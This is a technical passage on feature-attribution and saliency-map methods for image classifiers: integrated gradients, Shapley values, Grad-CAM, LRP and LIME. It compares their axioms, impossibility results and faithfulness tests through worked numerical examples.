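A one-input example shows why the average along the line matters. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The example compares g with the straight line f(x) = 0.25x, using baseline 0 and input 2.

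| | g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) = 0.25x |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 |

Gradient times input fails sum completeness on g, where the output rises by 1 and the attribution is 0. It also fails attribution monotonicity, because the input adds twice as much to g as to f, yet its attribution is smaller in g. The plain gradient has the same problem.

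The slope of g is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of 1/2 by the input change of 2 to get 1. With five steps, the method samples the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at only two of these points, so the estimate is 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. With one step, the method uses only the gradient at the endpoint, which makes it the same as gradient times input.

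Confident image classifiers run into this problem because a probability close to 1 has little room to rise. Gradient times input is exact for linear models with a zero baseline. Its attributions also add up correctly for ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants added at each layer. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that any method with sum completeness and a few other common axioms must stay close to gradient times input when a model is nearly linear.

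### Shapley values and Young's theorem

The table lists how much each of the bird's three patches changes the score in each of the six possible orders.

| Order | Head | Wing | Leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, leaf | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Head, leaf, wing | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.70 |
| Wing, head, leaf | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Wing, leaf, head | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
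| Leaf, head, wing | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Leaf, wing, head | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.492 | 0.292 | −0.083 | 0.70 |

Every row adds up to 0.70 because each step starts from the score where the previous one ended. The average of the rows therefore also adds up to 0.70, which proves sum completeness. If the wing contributes at least as much in a second classifier as in the first in every context, each number in its column stays the same or rises. The column's average then does too, which proves attribution monotonicity.

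Conversely, Young (1985) proved in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency (sum completeness), symmetry and strong monotonicity. Symmetry means that two patches with the same effect in every context get the same attribution. Young's strong monotonicity is the same as attribution monotonicity, but differs from the slope-based axiom of the same name in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*.

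Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a short proof that works by moving from one imaginary game to another. Applied to the bird, it shows why the head has to get 0.492. The table gives the rise in score above the empty picture for the original classifier and two invented ones. (The invented rises don't correspond to probabilities, but the theorem covers any numbers.)

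| Visible patches | Original | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wing | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head and wing | 0.80 | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| Head and leaf | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Wing and leaf | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.55 |

The patches are interchangeable in the third classifier, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them a third of −0.55, or −0.183. The leaf contributes the same amounts in the second classifier as in the third, so strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, requires its attribution to be −0.183 in the second classifier too. That leaves 0.983 for the head and wing, which are interchangeable in the second classifier and must get 0.492 each. The head contributes the same amounts in the original classifier as in the second, so its attribution in the original must also be 0.492.

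Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this theorem into machine learning with SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They call completeness "local accuracy" and monotonicity "consistency", and add a third property, "missingness", which requires features absent from the input to receive zero attribution. They state that only Shapley values satisfy all three, and that symmetry is redundant because consistency implies it.

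*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a mathematics thesis from the University of Amsterdam, disproves that last claim with a counterexample. The method in the counterexample reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. If two features score 1 separately and 3 together, the first one revealed gets 1 and the second gets 2, even though they are interchangeable. Each row of the bird's table of orders is a method of this kind, which satisfies sum completeness and attribution monotonicity but not symmetry. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present.

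The correction doesn't affect the guarantees for Shapley values, but it does affect Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. A method can satisfy both if it treats interchangeable patches differently.

### Sampling and superpixels

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of patches, which Sarpong and Commey say is generally infeasible with more than about 20 features. The earlier example has 196 patches. In practice, software either samples some of the orders or groups the pixels into a few large regions, called superpixels.

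Sampling orders preserves sum completeness exactly, since the attributions in every order add up to the correct total. Attribution monotonicity also holds if both classifiers are evaluated on the same sample of orders, but it can fail if they are evaluated on separate samples. For example, the earlier variant of the bird classifier adds 0.05 whenever the wing is visible, which raises the wing's exact Shapley value by 0.05. But if the original's sample contains only the order leaf, head, wing, and the variant's contains only head, wing, leaf, then the wing gets 0.35 in the original and 0.25 in the variant. Larger samples make such reversals less likely.

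With superpixels, the guarantees apply to regions of the image rather than individual pixels. Van Batenburg's example divides a 256 by 256 pixel image into four squares and hides a square by blacking it out. The Shapley values of the squares satisfy completeness and monotonicity, but they don't determine how to divide a square's value among its pixels.

The choice of regions can also change the attribution of a region that stays the same. If the bird's head and wing form a single patch, only two orders remain. The combined patch gets 0.75 and the leaf gets −0.05, compared with −0.083 when the head and wing are separate. The attributions sum to 0.70 in both cases. Comparing the leaf's attribution in two classifiers therefore makes sense only if both attributions use the same regions and baseline.

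Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it computes pixel attributions before any grouping, and adding them up by region leaves the total unchanged. XRAI builds regional maps this way but then divides each region's sum by its area, so the resulting values no longer add up to the difference in score.

### Which kind of monotonicity integrated gradients has

In their comparison of methods, Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as having neither consistency nor monotonicity, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a monotonicity axiom to characterise it. Both can be right because the axioms differ.

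Attribution monotonicity depends only on a function's values when each feature is fully hidden or fully visible. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the functions min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/3 both equal 1 when both features are visible and 0 otherwise. Each feature therefore contributes the same amount in both functions, so attribution monotonicity requires the same attributions for both. Integrated gradients violates this requirement. It gives 1 and 0 for the minimum, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, but 1/2 and 1/2 for the product. Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for both functions. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers for the minimum "somewhat subjective".

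Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's axiom requires that if one function is at least as steep in a feature as another at every point between baseline and input, the feature's attribution per unit of change is at least as large for the first function. Integrated gradients satisfies this because its attribution per unit of change is the average slope along the line from baseline to input. A function that is steeper everywhere also gains more when the feature goes from hidden to visible, but a function can gain more without being steeper everywhere. The axiom therefore covers fewer pairs of classifiers than attribution monotonicity and is easier to satisfy.

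The original paper argued in two steps that integrated gradients is the only suitable method. The first step is that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy a certain set of axioms. The second is that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric inputs alike. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found counterexamples to the first step, and other researchers found counterexamples to the second. For example, a path can be straight whenever two symmetric inputs have equal values and bend otherwise.

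Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved uniqueness from other sets of axioms. One set combines sum completeness with three others:

- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- Symmetric monotonicity: the slope comparison also applies between different inputs, such as x₁ in one model and x₂ in another.

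For ReLU networks, the theorem needs either a version of symmetric monotonicity that works at kinks or an additional axiom about signs, described below. Another set of axioms replaces monotonicity with proportionality and a requirement that changing an input's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, should not change its attribution. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's share of the credit should match its share of that sum. A further characterisation starts from products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the total for this function, while Shapley values split it equally.

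Non-decreasing positivity, the axiom about signs, connects these methods to unmasking monotonicity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. Shapley values have the corresponding property for hidden and visible patches. If a patch has a negative Shapley value, as the leaf does for the bird (−0.083), revealing it must lower the score in at least one context. The score can still fall when no Shapley value is negative, because a patch that lowers the score in one context can raise it by more in others.

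Sundararajan and colleagues found negative integrated gradients for pixels inside the lesions in a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina. Brightening some of those pixels would therefore lower the network's score for at least one darkened copy of the photograph.

### Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and LIME

Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the image, so it fails in the same way as gradient times input when the score levels off. If the chosen layer had a single value of 2, the map would be 0 if the rest of the network computed g and 0.5 if it computed 0.25x. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero and works at the resolution of a late layer, so it doesn't divide the score among the pixels.

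CAM, the method that Grad-CAM generalises, isn't complete either. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) also shows that adding the same constant to the feature maps of every class changes the CAM heatmap without changing any probability. The paper's alternative, CALM, changes the classifier so that it estimates the joint probability that the image belongs to a class and that the evidence for that class is at a given location. Summing these values over all locations gives the class's probability, so the map is complete by construction, but the change reduces classification accuracy somewhat.

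Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back from the output one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to what each added to its activation. The basic rule preserves the total, so the attributions add up to the image's score. This sum equals the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score if the baseline's score is zero. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, but this loses a little of the total at each layer.

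Relevance propagation doesn't have attribution monotonicity, because it depends on how a network carries out its computation. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, including an output of 1 at (3, 1). At that point, the basic rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Since the functions are identical, each input variable contributes the same in both networks, and attribution monotonicity would require equal attributions. DeepLIFT also violates attribution monotonicity on this pair of networks.

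Whether LIME's coefficients add up to the correct total depends on how its linear fit weights the partly hidden images. Giving all eight combinations of the bird's patches equal weight produces coefficients of 0.475 for the head, 0.275 for the wing and −0.10 for the leaf, a total of 0.65 instead of 0.70. LIME gives more weight to images close to the original, but this doesn't guarantee the correct total either. It also usually keeps only a few segments in the model, so a segment can drop out because others have become more important, even if its own contributions have grown. This violates attribution monotonicity.

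Lundberg and Lee proved that a different choice of weights, without the penalty that keeps the model small, turns the fit into an exact calculation of Shapley values. For M segments, a combination with s visible segments gets the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full picture, which forces the linear model to match both scores exactly and so guarantees sum completeness. With three patches, the other six combinations all get a weight of 1/3. Matching those two scores exactly is thus all that separates the bird's Shapley values from the equal-weight fit. Kernel SHAP, the method based on these weights, usually samples the combinations. It can still enforce the correct total, but it reproduces attribution monotonicity only approximately.

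The table gives the conditions under which each method has the two properties.

| Method | Sum completeness | Attribution monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No, even for most linear models | No; fails when the score levels off |
| Gradient times input | Only in special cases, such as linear models with a zero baseline | No; holds between linear models with a zero baseline |
| Grad-CAM | No | No; fails when the score levels off after the chosen layer |
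| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes, if the rule loses nothing and the baseline's score is zero | No; equivalent networks can get different attributions |
| LIME | Not with its usual weights | Not in general |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, if the gradient exists along almost all of the line; approximate with finitely many steps | No; has the weaker, slope-based form |
| Shapley values | Yes, for exact values and for averages over sampled orders | Yes, for exact values with the same patches and baseline; sampled values need the same orders for both classifiers |

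## Does satisfying the axioms make an explanation faithful?

A saliency map can satisfy sum completeness without containing any information about what the classifier responded to. For example, a map can assign the whole difference between the image's score and the baseline's score to one corner pixel, and zero to every other pixel. A flat map that spreads the same total evenly over the image is also complete and equally useless. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that sum completeness is easy to fake, because anyone can rescale a finished map until its values add up to the right total.

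Other axioms rule out both of these maps. The dummy axiom excludes the one-pixel map whenever the chosen pixel has no effect on the score. The flat map gives interchangeable patches equal attributions, so by Young's theorem it would match the Shapley values if it also satisfied attribution monotonicity. It doesn't match them, so it violates attribution monotonicity.

A longer list of axioms therefore excludes obviously nonsensical explanations. But methods that satisfy such a list, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, can still mislead people about how a classifier behaves.

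### Sensitivity and contribution in the same map

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region its score for an image x is w · x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed for that region. Srinivas and Fleuret say that a saliency map has weak dependence on the input if it depends only on the w and b of the region containing the image. Plain gradients have this property because the gradient is w.

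Sum completeness conflicts with weak dependence even for f(x) = 3x. With a baseline of 0, the attribution must be 3x, which changes with x even though the function has only one linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the conflict remains under their looser definition of completeness, which requires only that some fixed rule can recover the output from the saliency map and the image.

Their proof counts parameters. With D inputs, each region has D + 1 parameters and a map only D numbers, so two functions with different parameters must share the same map throughout some region. The rule receives the same map and the same image in both cases, so it has to return the same output. Two different linear functions can't agree throughout a region, so the rule is wrong for at least one of them. (The counting step assumes that the map changes continuously with the parameters. A discontinuous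 code could pack D + 1 numbers into D, though nobody could read the resulting heatmap.)

Also giving the rule a baseline and the baseline's map doesn't help in general. Recovery would then require the constants of the two functions to differ by the same amount in the image's region and the baseline's region. This holds if the network has no bias terms or if the image and baseline lie in the same region. Neither condition holds for ordinary image classifiers.

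Srinivas and Fleuret use integrated gradients to illustrate the conflict. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but integrated gradients ranks x₂ higher at the first input and ties the two at the second. Srinivas and Fleuret call these results counter-intuitive, but they correctly record each variable's contribution. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the output rises by 4, and x₂ accounts for 3 of that. The table shows where the output came from, while the gradient shows what a small change would do at the current input, and in general no single map can show both.

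### Giving credit to the bias terms

The alternative that Srinivas and Fleuret propose is to attribute part of the score to the network's bias terms. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that the output equals the gradient times the input, summed over all pixels. A bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the same result extends to networks with biases:

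f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The input gradients and the bias terms together form the full gradient, which recovers the score exactly without a baseline and stays constant within each region. The full gradient contains more than D numbers, so the impossibility proof does not apply to it.

The function that levels off, g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 2, the full gradient assigns 1 to the outer bias and 0 to both the inner bias and the input. At x = 0.5, it assigns 1 to the outer bias, −1 to the inner bias and 0.5 to the input, for a total of 0.5. The attributions sum to the output in both cases, but an explanation that attributes the score to a constant is hard to use when the question is about pixels.

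Each bias in a convolutional layer applies at every position in that layer, so its contributions form a small image. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these images into a saliency map with their FullGrad method, which takes their absolute values, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the photograph and adds them to the map of gradient times input. Because the result is a saliency map, the impossibility proof applies to it too, as they acknowledge.

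Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad against plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest and found that the output of a VGG-16 network changed least when FullGrad had ranked the pixels. They had first tried removing the highest-ranked pixels, but several methods then did about as well as a random choice, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the network's output wherever they are. In a second test, on small photographs, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trained a new classifier, whose accuracy fell most when FullGrad had chosen the pixels.

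A third test used saliency maps to choose which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. FullGrad did poorly because its maps use absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Keeping the signs improved this result but worsened the other two. The same exact decomposition can thus produce different saliency maps, which perform differently on these tests.

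### Predicting what happens when the input changes

People often use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a different input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that sum completeness and linearity do not guarantee that such predictions beat random guessing.

Suppose a model's score depends on a single pixel, which has a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline is black (0). In one model, the score rises from 0.4 at a brightness of 0.7 to 0.6 at 0.9. In another, it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over the same range. Both models score 0 at black and 0.5 at 0.8, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in both. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the score, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

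The reverse also happens. If the first model scored 1 at black, the attribution would be −0.5, even though the model would behave the same near 0.8.

For images with many pixels, the proof needs a weak form of linearity. If a model is a sum of functions, each of a single pixel, then each pixel's attribution must be the one it would get from its own function. A model that ignores all pixels but one then behaves like the example. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both.

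The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The inputs are continuous, and the baseline has some of its weight outside the range that the question is about. A black baseline usually satisfies this.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with a simple piecewise-linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

The result applies to anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the score rises or falls as the pixel's value increases. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct decisions when each hypothesis is true. Their sum can't exceed 1, which is also what you get by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

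These rates are for the worst models in the class, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that attributions are useless for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, using the functions axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. At an input of 1 and with a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

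*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, because integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both. The theorem is about what one can infer from methods that satisfy them.

Caraker and colleagues prove a result about rankings of features over a whole dataset. If two features are strongly correlated, retraining a model can reverse their order of importance. A ranking that stays the same across the retrained models must then be unfaithful to some of them or report a tie. They call a ranking "complete" if it has no ties, so their theorem isn't about sum completeness. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, but the survey doesn't show how often a heatmap of a single photograph would change.

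### How the theorem fares on real networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on two practical tasks. The recourse task is to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, as when a loan applicant asks what to change. The spurious-feature task is to determine whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output to get the correct answers, then checked how well the attributions predicted them. Three of the datasets contained images: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For these, they sampled ten pixels from each example.

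Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

The image results support the warning about heatmaps but provide little evidence about completeness itself, because plain gradients also failed and they don't satisfy completeness. Questions about single pixels may be too hard. Changing one pixel barely affects the score of most images, and SHAP approximated its values by hiding groups of pixels. People looking at a heatmap usually ask about an object or a patch. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test groups.

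Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. For the watermark, this means setting its pixels to random values and checking whether the output changes. If the model's output can't change faster than a known limit, they can calculate how many runs are enough. With ten pixels, a 5% change in their values and a threshold of a 1% change in output, about 20,000 runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. For one pixel with the same limits, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method can test a specific suspicion but can't replace a map of the whole image.

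### Which combinations of axioms contradict each other

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed completeness together with sensitivity and linearity, and their method satisfies all three. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use "sensitivity" to mean the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature with no effect get zero attribution. They prove that small changes to this set make it inconsistent.

Completeness can be defined without a baseline by requiring the attributions to add up to the score itself. This definition conflicts with sensitivity if a classifier gives every image a score of 0.3. No pixel affects the score, so sensitivity requires every pixel's attribution to be zero, but completeness requires a total of 0.3. The full gradient avoids this contradiction by assigning the 0.3 to a bias term.

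Another change is to make sensitivity local, so that a feature gets zero if it has no effect near the input. For example, a function of two features could be 0 when x₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, with a baseline on the negative side. At an input far to the positive side, small changes to either feature have no effect, so local sensitivity gives both features zero, but completeness requires their attributions to add up to 1.

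This second contradiction matters for anyone reading a heatmap. A confident classifier may not react to any small change in a photograph, in which case no pixel has a local effect on the score. A complete map must still distribute the full difference in score between the photograph and the baseline among the pixels. Its large values reflect that difference and may not show what the classifier is sensitive to at the photograph itself.

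The usual symmetry axiom requires two interchangeable features to get equal attributions when their values are equal. In a third proof, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring equal attributions even when the values differ contradicts completeness, sensitivity and linearity. This is less of a problem for the usual axioms, because the stronger requirement is unreasonable. For example, in the sum x₁ + x₂, a feature with value 5 should get more credit than one with value 0.

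They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. Their framework assigns attributions to simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and builds a network's attributions from these. Instead of choosing axioms, one chooses how to weight different parts of the input space. One natural weighting gives each feature the average output over all values of the other features, and these averages don't generally add up to the score.

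### What a positive or negative sign means

A weaker requirement than correct magnitudes is correct signs. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, call an attribution method qualitatively faithful if a positive attribution means that increasing the feature raises the output and decreasing it lowers it, with the reverse for a negative attribution. The method is locally faithful if this holds for small enough changes, and globally faithful if it holds for changes of any size.

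Their main example has a single input, x, and the output 1/(1 + exp(−x²)). The output is 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.50 at x = 0 and rises to 0.73 at x = 1. Starting from −0.5, a small increase lowers the output and a large one raises it, so neither sign is correct for every change. The closer the input is to 0, the smaller the range in which a sign can be correct.

The gradient is locally faithful for every differentiable classifier, and no locally faithful method can give a feature the opposite sign to a non-zero gradient. The gradient is also globally faithful if the classifier is monotonic, which here means that each feature pushes the output in one direction throughout its range. Without monotonicity, the sign is reliable only near the input, and the theory provides no general rule for how near. Hiding a patch usually changes its pixels a lot, so the gradient's sign doesn't show whether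 hiding the patch would raise or lower the score.

Sum completeness can force an attribution to have the wrong sign even for small changes in the input. In the same example, suppose the baseline is −2, where the output is 0.98. The attribution at x = 1 must then be 0.73 − 0.98 = −0.25, although a small increase in x would raise the output.

Potyka and colleagues also compared attributions with the weights of logistic regression models on three tabular datasets of measurements. The average rank correlation was 1 for gradients and at least 0.98 for LIME, but 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. They conclude that SHAP can be highly misleading for continuous data. However, the comparison favours gradients because the weights, like gradients, measure sensitivity. In a linear model, a Shapley value is the weight multiplied by the feature's difference from its average, so a feature with a large weight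 and a nearly average value rightly has a Shapley value near zero. The low correlations show that Shapley values are a poor guide to the weights, but not that they misreport contributions.

### Asking for completeness in parts of the image

Haddad and colleagues accept that sum completeness is too weak and try to strengthen it. Their 2025 method, soft local completeness, applies the requirement to many partly hidden versions of the image. For each version, the attributions of the visible pixels should add up to the score of that partial image minus the score of the baseline, an all-black image.

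No map can usually meet this requirement exactly. For the bird, the head alone raises the score by 0.60 and the wing alone by 0.30, so their attributions would have to be 0.60 and 0.30. Together they raise it by only 0.80. The method therefore minimises the mismatches, which Haddad and colleagues call completeness gaps. If r(m) is the rise in score when mask m leaves |m| pixels visible, a(m) is the sum of their attributions and M is the number of masks, the main part of the objective is

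1/(2M) · Σₘ (r(m) − a(m))² / |m|

Dividing by |m| spreads each correction evenly over the visible pixels. With a single mask and a step size of 1, one step closes the gap exactly. Two penalties favour smooth maps with few large values, so the results look compact partly because of the method. The masks hide random patches, and the classifier scores each masked image only once. The search then adjusts the map in 500 steps without needing the network's gradients.

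Without the penalties, this objective gives 0.52 for the head, 0.29 for the wing and −0.06 for the leaf when applied to all the bird's combinations. These are close to the Shapley values of 0.49, 0.29 and −0.08 because the method, like LIME and Kernel SHAP, is a linear fit to masked images, but with different weights. The scores add up to 0.75 instead of the 0.70 that sum completeness requires, because the method gives up an exact match on the full picture to get a better overall fit to the partial ones.

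The table compares it with other methods. The insertion-minus-deletion scores are percentages for DenseNet201 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. FunnyBirds is a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, and the classifier is trained on images with missing parts. The last column shows overlap with human-drawn outlines of the objects. Deep Integrated Explanations applies the idea of integrated gradients to the network's internal layers.

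| Method | Insertion minus deletion | FunnyBirds, ResNet50 | Overlap with outline, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft local completeness | 51.4 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.9 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Deep Integrated Explanations | 42.1 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Extremal perturbations | 42.1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| FullGrad | 22.4 | 0.70 | not reported |

On a small vision transformer, soft local completeness scored 54.0 for insertion minus deletion, and the best competing method scored 42.0. A variant of soft local completeness scored 58.0, but it uses this same measure to pick the best map for each image, so comparing its score with the others isn't fair.

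Even the standard version has an advantage here, since it fits its maps to partly hidden images and the test also uses such images. FunnyBirds is a more independent test because the classifier saw birds with missing parts during training. The lead is smaller there, and it almost disappears on a larger transformer (0.88 against 0.87).

The table also gives some direct evidence on whether sum completeness matters. Grad-CAM lacks it and integrated gradients has it, yet Grad-CAM scores higher in all three columns. Haddad and colleagues conclude from results like these that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The one-pixel map already proves that it isn't sufficient. The claim that it isn't necessary depends on trusting the tests, although three quite different tests rank these two methods in the same order.

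### What the axioms are good for

Sarpong and Commey defend axioms as the best way to compare methods. A proof that a method has a property holds for every dataset and network the proof covers, whereas a benchmark result may not carry over to another architecture. Axioms also help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, asking which of two such explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

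Proofs can also show that methods with different origins are closely related, which comparing heatmaps by eye wouldn't establish. For example, a common version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the steps between baseline and input become small.

Sum completeness is also easy to check by adding up the attributions, and it gives them a unit. The wing's Shapley value of 0.29 is its share of a 0.70 rise in the score, so one can compare it with the wing's share for another photograph or another classifier. Without such a rule, multiplying every value in a map by ten would not change the map's meaning.

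These advantages don't make an axiom necessary for every purpose. Someone who only wants to know which patch matters most needs the patches ranked correctly, but doesn't need the scores to have a unit. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark can change the watermark and run the classifier again, without computing an attribution. Axioms matter most when the question is what share of a total each part of the image contributes. Even then, the answer depends on the baseline, which the axioms don't specify.

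## Do the numerical tests of monotonicity and faithfulness agree with one another?

Numerical tests often disagree about which saliency map is best, and a single test can rank maps differently when the baseline changes. Two of the tests are called "monotonicity", but a perfect result on either doesn't show that the classifier has unmasking monotonicity.

### How the tests work

The step-by-step test in AIX360, the IBM toolkit from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, reveals the patches with positive attributions, from the smallest attribution to the largest, and requires the probability to rise each time. The rank correlation in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* compares the absolute values of the attributions with the error from not knowing each feature. It averages that error over many possible values of the missing feature instead of using a single baseline. The score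 from the insertion and deletion curves depends only on how the attributions rank the pixels.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, point out a weakness of deleting pixels cumulatively. The lowest-ranked pixels disappear only after all the others have gone, so the curve doesn't show their separate effect. The alternative that Wu and colleagues propose, SaCo, sorts the pixels by attribution and divides them into equal groups. It replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value and records how far the probability drops. It then compares every pair of groups:

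F = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the total attribution of group i, and both sums cover all pairs in which sᵢ is at least sⱼ. The sign is plus if hiding group i lowers the probability at least as much as hiding group j, and minus otherwise. F ranges from −1 to 1, and a wrongly ordered pair lowers F more when its two attributions are far apart.

The table shows the results of these four tests on four maps of the bird from the three-patch example. The attributions in each map add up to 0.70, so all four have sum completeness. A hidden patch takes its baseline value, and each patch is its own group for SaCo.

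| Attributions of head, wing, leaf | AIX360 test | Rank correlation | Insertion minus deletion | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.29, −0.08 (Shapley values) | pass | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.35, 0.40, −0.05 | pass | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.10, 0.65, −0.05 | pass | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.10, 0.60 | fail | −1 | −0.15 | −1 |

The second and third maps both rank the wing above the head, which is wrong by every measure in the table of scores. They still pass the AIX360 test, because revealing the head and then the wing raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70 to 0.90. Only SaCo distinguishes these two maps, because the other tests depend on the order of the attributions and not on their size. Li and colleagues criticize deletion curves for the same reason, using the attributions (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) as an example. Both produce the same curve, although the second makes the third feature look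 far more important than the others.

Li and colleagues score each map for soundness and completeness. Suppose again that the head holds three units of the information the network uses, the wing two and the leaf none. The last map in the table marks the wing and the leaf, so its completeness is 2/5. Only 0.10 of its total attribution of 0.70 falls on a useful patch, so its soundness is 1/7. The other three maps, including the two that rank the wing first, put all their positive attribution on the head and wing, so they score 1 on both measures.

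### What a perfect score leaves open

The Shapley map scores perfectly on the AIX360 test, the rank correlation and SaCo, although the classifier violates unmasking monotonicity when the leaf is revealed alongside the head. The AIX360 test does not detect this because it never reveals the leaf. The rank correlation and SaCo both use the picture with only the wing hidden, which shows the head and leaf together, but they compare it with the full picture, not with the head alone.

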